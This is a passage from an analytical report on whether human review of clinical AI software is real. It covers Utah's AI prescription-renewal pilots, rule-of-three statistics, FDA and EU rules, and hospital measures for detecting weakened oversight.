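Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree to waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field also signs. The office published its signed agreement with Doctronic under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, although press reports often date it to January 2026, when the state announced it.

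Under the agreement, the software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The patient proves her identity, photographs the pill bottle or label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and her condition. The software then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

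The plan has three phases:

1. A physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly, and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed plan requires review of all of them.

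The plan for Doctronic lists benchmarks for the first phase, including how often the software approves a request and how often a physician reviewer agrees with its decisions (the concordance rate), but it doesn't state what rate would be good enough. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tool ordinarily has to meet a numerical agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring, and missing a benchmark stops the advance. Doctronic has no published threshold, so the office has to judge whether its results are good enough.

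The office's director can also change the plan. He must consult the state's Division of Professional Licensing and put the change in writing, but under this clause he doesn't need the division's consent. Another clause requires both parties to sign changes to the agreement as a whole.

The office has already changed the requirement for entering the second phase. The software originally qualified after 250 patients (the office now describes this as 250 prescriptions). Now each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must still approve the move. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had reported a limit per drug class in January, but the signed agreement contained none. If the groups match the drug classes in the agreement, which lists at least nine, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group reaches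 the second phase. The office also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

In April 2026 the state confirmed that the pilot was still in its first phase, and Fierce Healthcare reported the same about seven months after the January announcement. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026. The office's published answers, which were still online late that month, don't mention an extension or a move to the second phase.

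Two later pilots have stricter written conditions for giving the software more authority. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the one for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In the other, Nolla Health's app goes beyond renewals by diagnosing acne from photographs and issuing a first prescription for a cream or gel.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Condition for moving on | Review afterwards |
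|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | State approval, no numerical pass mark | All of the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Over 98% agreement | All of the next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement, then a monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients, two physicians per prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Weekly, then at least 10% a month |

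A hard stop in Nolla's pilot is a rule that blocks the software from prescribing to certain patients, such as those who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. In its published answers, the state requires two independent physicians in the first stage, although several press accounts mention only one.

Reports also differ on the second stage. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists 400 patients with weekly reviews, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists 500 with daily reviews. The state's answers support weekly reviews but don't include the number of patients. They also require agreement across "hundreds of cases" before the first gate opens, which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

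If a serious harm or critical failure occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. This condition is valuable because it specifies how the software loses authority as well as how it gains it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Its pass marks don't follow this rule consistently. Doctronic has no required agreement rate, yet its list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a wrong renewal could cause a fatal bleed. Nolla needs 95% agreement for acne creams. Its app does start new treatments, but the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

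### What the first results show

The state published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026. It gave percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| The software's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First reviewer wanted more information, second thought renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Renew | Neither reviewer was satisfied | 2 |
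| Pass to a physician | Reviewer agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Reviewer thought this too cautious | 9 |

The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two reviewers agreed with 97%. The higher figure is biased in the software's favor because the second reviewer, also a physician, looked only at cases the first had questioned, so her opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. She might have questioned a few of the renewals the first reviewer approved if she had looked at some of those too.

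In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study in which its software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company's founders were among the study's authors, and the cases were not renewals. The reviewers in the pilot were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both Nolla's gate and Legion's, but that may reflect the gates as much as the software. State officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with each other. If two good physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, even a perfect program would probably fail a 98% gate unless its reviewers learned to apply the same standard. Reviewers could also bring the rate up to 98% by objecting less, so a rising agreement rate may mean that they are checking less.

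The disagreements did not look very dangerous. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements it had reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the software, but the office thought harm to ordinary users unlikely.

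The office also acknowledges that it has no robust evidence yet, because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. That schedule is reasonable for safety, but it leaves the main argument for the transfer untested. As long as a physician must approve every renewal, the office can't measure how much time patients would save without that approval.

Vendors also face commercial pressure to widen their software's role. If Doctronic's software approved all nine requests that it had passed on too cautiously, it would renew 81% instead of 72%. The same adjustment might lead it to approve some of the 19 that physicians thought it was right to pass on. The office wrote in its data sheet on these results, quoted by TechTarget, that it isn't rushing to make the software less cautious. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*)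 that he hopes to treat patients from age 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor whom the state lists as an adviser, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, asked the state in a letter dated 20 April 2026 to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which complained that the board had heard of the agreement with Doctronic only after it was made. They argued that every prescription renewal needs a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

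The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The directors of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and suggested that members had bypassed the open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to review agreement rates and other results with them.

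The reply dealt well with the immediate danger, since the software couldn't yet issue anything alone. It was less convincing about the later phases, which made the pilot controversial. The officials promised to require consistent safety before moving on, but the agreement has no number the board could use to check that judgement.

The state had a strong claim, at least under its own law, that the transfer was authorised. The legislature had created the power, the head of the licensing division had signed, and the board had no veto. Speaking of the lines that determine who does what in medicine, AI office director Zach Boyd said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". Whether federal law treats such software as a medical device is a separate question. But the transfer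 was not very open to the board, even though Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and promised it the benchmark results.

The board has since gained influence. It set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals, and officials have asked for its help in assessing about 40 of them. According to HealthDay, Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. The board still can't stop a pilot, but choosing that physician may give it more authority than its formal role suggests.

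The agreement also weakens one kind of accountability. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. Yet the licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but this keeps her from becoming a moral crumple zone as far as her licence is concerned. It also means that her name on a renewal guarantees less than a pharmacist might assume.

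### The rule of three

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)^250. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time comes from solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

where *n* is the number of cases. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 250 clean cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2%, and after 1,250 it is about 0.24%.

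A program that handles 10,000 renewals would make 120 serious errors at a rate of 1.2%, or 24 at 0.24%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the clean record can't show that. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

A test that requires 250 cases without a serious error is good at stopping a bad program. Software that made a serious error in one case out of 20 would have almost no chance of passing, while software that made one in 1,000 would pass 78% of the time.

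The limit also applies only to the kind of case in the sample. If 4% of the first 250 renewals are for blood thinners, that is ten cases, and ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Utah's change to 250 prescriptions per drug group therefore matters, because a clean record on allergy pills no longer counts towards releasing blood thinners.

Nolla's rule about hard stops has the same weakness. If five of the first 100 patients have a condition that should block the prescription and the software catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. The state could test this much better, without endangering anyone, by adding several hundred made-up patients with those conditions.

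A program can also reach a pass mark for agreement by luck. If physicians would agree with it 92% of the time in the long run, it would still reach 95% in a sample of 100 about 18% of the time. And an agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a missing laboratory result or a dangerous interaction.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper limit after 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4%. Some errors may not be visible in the file. If a patient forgets to mention a stomach ulcer, the reviewer has the same incomplete history as the software and will not notice the error.

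Monthly sampling finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error in every 1,000, or about 12 a year. Physicians who review 5% of its renewals have a 45% chance of seeing at least one of those errors in that year, and those who review 10% have a 70% chance. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal others sooner.

Finally, none of these gates measures how often physicians make serious errors when they renew prescriptions. If their rate is 2%, a program with an upper limit of 1.2% would already be safer. If it is 0.1%, 1,250 clean cases wouldn't be enough to justify the transfer on safety grounds. Utah could find out by having reviewers judge a mix of physician and software renewals without knowing which is which. Unlike MASAI, this wouldn't measure health outcomes, but it would compare the software with the physician renewals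 it is meant to replace.

### One pilot at the controls

European aviation regulators have been more reluctant to remove a person. Aircraft makers proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during cruise while the other rests, which is called extended minimum-crew operations. The autopilot already does most of the flying in cruise, so a trial would probably consist of thousands of uneventful hours.

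In 2025, EASA published the results of a research project on letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, they could not sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying alone might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, would have nobody to catch mistakes, and would have trouble taking toilet breaks. A colleague woken in an emergency may need several minutes to think clearly.

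The second pilot is most useful in rare events, which a trial period would rarely include. Designers of large aircraft must show that a catastrophic system failure is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through flying alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Regulators therefore have to analyse what could go wrong and whether someone or something else would catch it. This analysis revealed what the second pilot contributes.

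Utah's testing of software in live use is easier to defend for acne creams, because a patient can stop using one if her skin reacts. An airliner crash is irreversible, and a bleed caused by a wrongly renewed blood thinner may be too. EASA is now studying whether smarter cockpits could make flights with two pilots safer, before anyone uses them to justify flying with one pilot.

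## What do laws and regulators require?

No single law settles what software may decide. Utah could waive its own prescribing rules for Doctronic, but not federal law. Device law covers what a manufacturer may sell and for which purpose, insurance law covers who may refuse to pay for care, and liability law covers who pays after an injury. Many of these rules assume that a qualified person will check the software's output, but few provide a way to find out whether that person does.

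### Decision support that isn't a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted part of clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that a program must meet to stay outside device law:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
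2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as laboratory results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is close to a test of whether the professional keeps real authority, but it applies to what the maker intends the product to allow rather than what physicians do with it. A program that shows its sources clearly can stay exempt even if every physician in a hospital accepts its advice without checking it.

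FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, which patients the data came from and how well the software performed. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could show that physicians understand an explanation, but understanding one is easier than catching a wrong recommendation at the end of a shift.

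FDA's examples of exempt software include reminders for preventive care and drug interaction and allergy warnings like those that prescribers in Birmingham nearly always overrode. A maker can decide that its product qualifies without applying to FDA, so FDA doesn't normally review such software before its release or when it is updated.

A small change can bring a program back under device law, and its maker is responsible for noticing when this happens. FDA would not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Likewise, a program may draft a summary from a radiologist's written findings, but it is a regulated device if it also analyses the image. Software that advises patients or their carers can't use the exemption.

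### The January 2026 revision

FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with another on 29 January. The main change concerns software that recommends only one option. FDA still considers that a program giving a specific directive fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

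When software recommends one antibiotic instead of listing three, the physician no longer has to choose, only to agree. Recommending a single option is level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation, and the physician can easily end up just clicking to accept. The software's maker also makes the first judgement about whether only one option is appropriate. FDA can change its policy at any time, because guidance is not binding and the program may still legally be a device.

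FDA still excludes software for urgent decisions, but mostly under a different criterion. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) explains that FDA removed most of the language that excluded time-critical software under the third criterion and made time pressure a factor under the fourth. Under the current text, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

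This reasoning covers urgency but not workload. The pharmacist with 96 seconds per order has no more time for a proper review than a doctor in an emergency, even if none of her orders is urgent. The software maker can't know how many orders a hospital will give her, and FDA's test doesn't require anyone to get that number from the hospital.

FDA also relaxed its requirements for explanation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the 2022 requirements as virtually impossible to meet and notes that makers also wanted to protect proprietary information. A shorter explanation may help, since a physician is more likely to read one paragraph than 20 pages, but it gives her less information to use when she suspects the software is wrong.

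### Approving updates in advance

A device maker may have to apply to FDA again when it changes its product significantly. This is slow for software that changes every few months, so FDA can approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan with the device application. The maker can then introduce the changes described in the plan without applying again.

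Suppose a program moves CT scans with suspected bleeds to the front of a radiologist's queue. The plan might let the maker retrain the program on new scans as long as it still catches at least 90% of the bleeds in a fixed test set. Removing normal-looking scans from the queue would be a different purpose, so the maker would probably need a new application. FDA has published a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers tell when a change requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

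Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022 and limited how devices changed under them can be used to clear new ones. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version that existed before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate. Without this rule, a device altered by a series of small changes could become the baseline for the next product, much as NASA accepted O-ring damage on one flight and then used it as the baseline for the next.

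FDA can also require updated labels, performance checks and notices if the device doesn't work as intended, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises statutes. These conditions concern the device, not the staff around it. A hospital may have cut its second reader since FDA approved the plan, and the same update is then riskier there than FDA assumed. FDA's approval means that the maker may release the update, but someone at the hospital still has to decide whether the division of work should stay the same. (Management of change procedures in the chemical industry cover this kind of case.)

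Advance approval works best for changes that the maker can foresee. Yang argues in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that plans for such changes are less suited to products built on general-purpose AI models, whose behaviour can shift unexpectedly. The company that supplies the underlying model may also change it without involving the device maker.

FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI devices, announced in FDA (2026). According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper would grade risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision. FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a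 product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, has campaigned for this trade-off.

Under such a scheme, a maker could lower its product's risk grade by having a clinician supervise it. Whether the supervision was real would matter a great deal, and the maker would have a reason not to examine it closely. The scheme is not yet policy. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that it would almost certainly need new legislation, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments.

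### Insurance refusals in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional who is competent to judge the clinical issues may do so, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

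The law lets insurers use software to sort or approve requests. It requires a human only for decisions that go against the patient, which are also the ones that save the insurer money. The software must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, so a prediction based only on how long similar patients stayed in a nursing home would not be enough.

The duty falls on the insurer, which can't pass it to the vendor. The insurer must periodically review the software's performance and keep the software open to inspection by state regulators. Changing vendors or updating the program doesn't change the rule about who decides.

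SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. A doctor who signs refusals without opening any files would break the law, but regulators couldn't tell from her signature. They would need records of how long she spent on each case, like Cigna's internal figures. A patient can ask for an independent medical review of a refusal, but the review tests whether the refusal was right, not whether the insurer's doctor made the decision.

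Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, is more explicit about the reviewer's independence. It requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or health plans that employers fund themselves, so many Americans get no protection from them.

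The federal government may also challenge some state laws. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a December 2025 presidential order that directs federal agencies to look for state AI rules that conflict with national priorities. The order doesn't remove the states' authority over medical practice. A law about who may deny care is probably easier to defend than a law about AI in general, since states have long regulated both doctors and insurers.

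### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, though the trials of training suggest that awareness alone offers limited protection.

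Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, point out that Article 14 gives little detail on how to make oversight effective. They imagine a clinic that introduces a program that gets better results than its physicians. The clinic asks the physicians only to confirm or question the output and, because this takes less time, gives them more patients. The physicians end up accepting nearly everything, even though the program has all the controls the law requires.

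Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system, and partly covers this clinic's situation. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may be dangerous and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A case manager who risks dismissal for departing from a prediction arguably lacks authority, and a physician with ten seconds per case arguably lacks support. Courts haven't yet decided what either term means in Article 26.

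Under Article 25, a hospital takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If a hospital bought a general chatbot for drafting letters and then set it up to rank emergency patients by urgency, the hospital would have to document, test and assess the chatbot as if it had developed it. The original supplier would have to help by providing information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

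This works for a deliberate change of purpose but less well for a gradual one. If physicians gradually start using a program's summaries to decide whom to see first, nobody has reconfigured anything or written down a new purpose. The hospital may be breaching its duty to follow the instructions, but it is much less clear that it has become a provider. The Act also doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned it and included it in the original assessment, an exception that resembles the American change control plans. Yang notes that defining a material change in practice remains difficult.

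Hospitals don't have to meet these duties yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking emergency patients. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Existing device law applies in the meantime.

### Liability for updates

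The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply sooner, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI and programs that run in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The previous directive still covers older products.

A maker can normally escape liability if the defect didn't exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. In the sepsis example, raising the alert threshold left ten more patients with sepsis unflagged. If the vendor had raised the threshold in an update, one of those patients could sue the vendor even though the program worked well when the hospital bought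 it. The patient might still lose, because a court could find that fewer false alarms justified the higher threshold.

It is hard for a patient to prove a defect in complex software, so courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the patient shows that it is likely.

Under the directive, the maker owes the patient the same compensation even if a physician should have caught the error. The maker may be able to recover part of it from the hospital, and the patient can still sue the physician for negligence under national law. Giorgetti and colleagues worry that physicians will become "liability sponges", an idea similar to Elish's moral crumple zone. The directive reduces that risk when a patient can show a defect, but not when the software worked as intended and the hospital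 gave the physician too little time to check its output.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that these requirements can do harm. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviewed suggests that people often can't. They accept wrong advice, reject good advice and can add biases of their own.

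If so, the requirement gives little protection and makes a poor system easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person rather than on those who chose the system. Green calls for institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency adopts the algorithm.

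The mammography experiment supports much of his premise, but the very experienced readers still caught many errors. An imperfect reviewer may be well worth having, provided nobody assumes the software is safe just because someone reviews its output.

Another reply is that people do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other functions, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility and treating the affected person with dignity. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a refusal and complain to the doctor's licensing board. Green could fairly answer that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a case has no reasons of her own to give.

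Giorgetti and colleagues would keep the requirement and make it effective through training and enough time to evaluate each output. This would help their imagined clinic, but it would also use up much of the time the software saved, and many hospitals buy software to save time.

Institutional oversight can fail too. The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX and still agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Green's proposal depends on reviewers who understand the system and can reject it, so some of his doubts about individual overseers also apply to committees.

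A requirement or promise of human review can make a system look legitimate, but it can also give people harmed by the system grounds to challenge it later, as in the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth.

Green's objection applies most strongly to rules that require only that a person be present or able to intervene. Article 14 requires somewhat more, and Article 26 still more, because it covers overseers' authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must be able to catch.

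### How a breach could come to light

| Rule | Who must act | After a change | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Software maker | Maker checks the four criteria again | FDA examines the product or its marketing, perhaps after a complaint |
| Change control plan | Device maker | Changes outside the plan may need a new application | FDA inspections, reports of malfunctions and injuries |
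| California's SB 1120 | Insurer | Insurer reviews the software periodically | State audits, patients' complaints |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 25 and 26 | Provider and deployer | A new purpose can turn the deployer into a provider | Regulators' checks, logs, reports of serious incidents |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Maker stays liable for updates it controls | A claim after someone is hurt |

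Most of these routes start with a product's documents or with an injury. An inspector who finds a trained reviewer, a working stop button and a signature on every decision has little reason to look further. No one will complain about errors that everyone, including the reviewer, misses.

The clearest rulings on whether a human review was real come from outside medicine, under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software detected suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic because Uber hadn't shown that they had a real influence on the outcome.

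In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that assigns intensive care beds by a sepsis score, although the court did not consider such a case and Article 22 has exceptions.

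Both courts considered who had real authority, not only who had the formal right to decide. In the Uber case, the company had to show what its reviewers had contributed, which also helped the drivers. American patients have had a harder time because they must first obtain an insurer's internal records to learn how long its doctors spent on each refusal. No regulator appears to have published a penalty under SB 1120 that depended on whether a doctor had really reviewed a case. Insurers may be complying, or nobody may have compared their signatures with their time logs yet.

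## How can an organisation tell that a boundary has moved?

Comparing a doctor's signatures with her time log can expose the most obvious failures of review, but most changes are harder to see. To detect them, a hospital needs a record of the division of work approved by a body with the authority to do so, and a measurement of how staff used the software in its first weeks. Without that measurement, a manager who finds that pharmacists reject 0.3% of the software's recommendations can't know whether they used to reject more.

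### The better score belongs to the weaker check

The concordance rate is the share of the software's decisions that a human reviewer agrees with. It is easy to calculate, and two of Utah's prescribing pilots use it as a pass mark. Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Concordance rate | Errors she lets through |
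|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99.2% | 20 |
| 30 | 99.7% | 70 |

The second reviewer has the higher concordance rate but lets through three and a half times as many errors. In practice, reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If the second reviewer wrongly rejected 50 of them, her rate would fall to 99.2% too, and the hospital couldn't tell the two apart by concordance rate.

Changes in the rejection rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose a hospital team used to reject 80 of every 10,000 recommendations and now rejects 30, and all the rejected recommendations were wrong. The software may have improved from 100 errors to about 38, in which case the team still catches 80% of them and misses about eight. Or the software may still make 100 errors, in which case the team now catches 30% and misses 70. The hospital can't tell which has happened without a separate estimate of the software's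 errors.

### What the routine figures show

| Measure | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often people reject the software's output | Falls when the software improves and when people stop checking |
| Appropriateness of overrides | Whether people had good reasons for rejecting it | Leaves out the wrong recommendations they accepted |
| Concordance rate | How often reviewer and software agree | Rises when reviewers miss more errors |
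| Time spent on review | Whether a proper check was possible | An open file may go unread, and a good display saves time |
| Edits to drafts | How much of the software's text people keep | Counts changes of style along with corrections |
| Use of emergency routes | How often people skip a check | Rises in real emergencies and misses unrecorded workarounds |
| Approved and actual permissions | What the software can do without approval | Doesn't show how far people rely on it |

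Published override rates vary too much to establish a normal rate, so a hospital has to compare its current rate with its own past rates. It should also track different kinds of warning separately. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that software alerts and patient-monitor alarms need separate measures because they come from different sources and call for different responses.

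Review time is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be adequate. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a longer review isn't always a better one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A manager might have mistaken their speed for less careful checking, or their confidence for better checking.

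Edits to drafts are also hard to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in software-written notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physician at the top of that range may be the most careful or may dislike the software's style. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, clinicians corrected details such as drug doses, but they also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between headings. The number of words changed doesn't show how important an edit is, since changing "left" to "right" in a surgical note could prevent an operation on the wrong side.

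A hospital learns more by checking whether physicians correct a known error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced kept it. The audit also found six omissions, but when the same physicians wrote notes on those cases without the software, they left out the same item 58% of the time. Without that comparison, the hospital might have blamed the software for omissions that its physicians often make without it.

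The total number of emergency overrides can mislead too. Vanderbilt could not have used a monthly total to distinguish overrides caused by slow cabinets from those that had become habitual. A breakdown by drug, hour and date, compared with the date of the repair, might have shown the difference.

Permissions are the easiest to check, because a script can compare the live settings with the approved list every night. It should read the settings rather than a manual log, which may be incomplete, as the Boston hospital discovered with its lead-test reminder. A match doesn't rule out erosion, since clinicians can come to rely on a program for more than the hospital approved without anyone changing its permissions.

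A hospital could also track errors that are discovered later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do this for work their software produces, recording what kind of human review it had, how serious each defect was and how long it took to find. In a hospital, however, these figures depend on reports from the people whose checking is in question. Staff interviewed in an Australian health district for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* said that front-line clinicians were the main way of discovering errors caused by the record system. If pharmacists and nurses check less, they will report fewer errors, and the hospital's figures may improve as the boundary moves.

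### Reviewing without the software's answer

To estimate the software's error rate, a hospital can give a random sample of cases to a professional who hasn't seen the software's answers. When she and the software disagree, a third person decides which is right, without knowing which answer came from the software. The hospital then checks what the routine reviewer did with each case the software got wrong. This method misses cases in which the software and the first professional make the same mistake.

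*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. The mammography experiments that gave readers wrong suggestions support this. A hospital could also hide the software's answer from its routine reviewers in a random share of cases until they have recorded their own.

Blinded review is slow. Reviewing 1,000 cases at four minutes each takes 67 hours, and if the software is wrong 1% of the time, those cases would contain only about ten errors. If the routine reviewers caught eight of the ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Planted test cases avoid this problem because the hospital knows the right answers in advance and can include as many errors as it needs.

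### False threats at the airport

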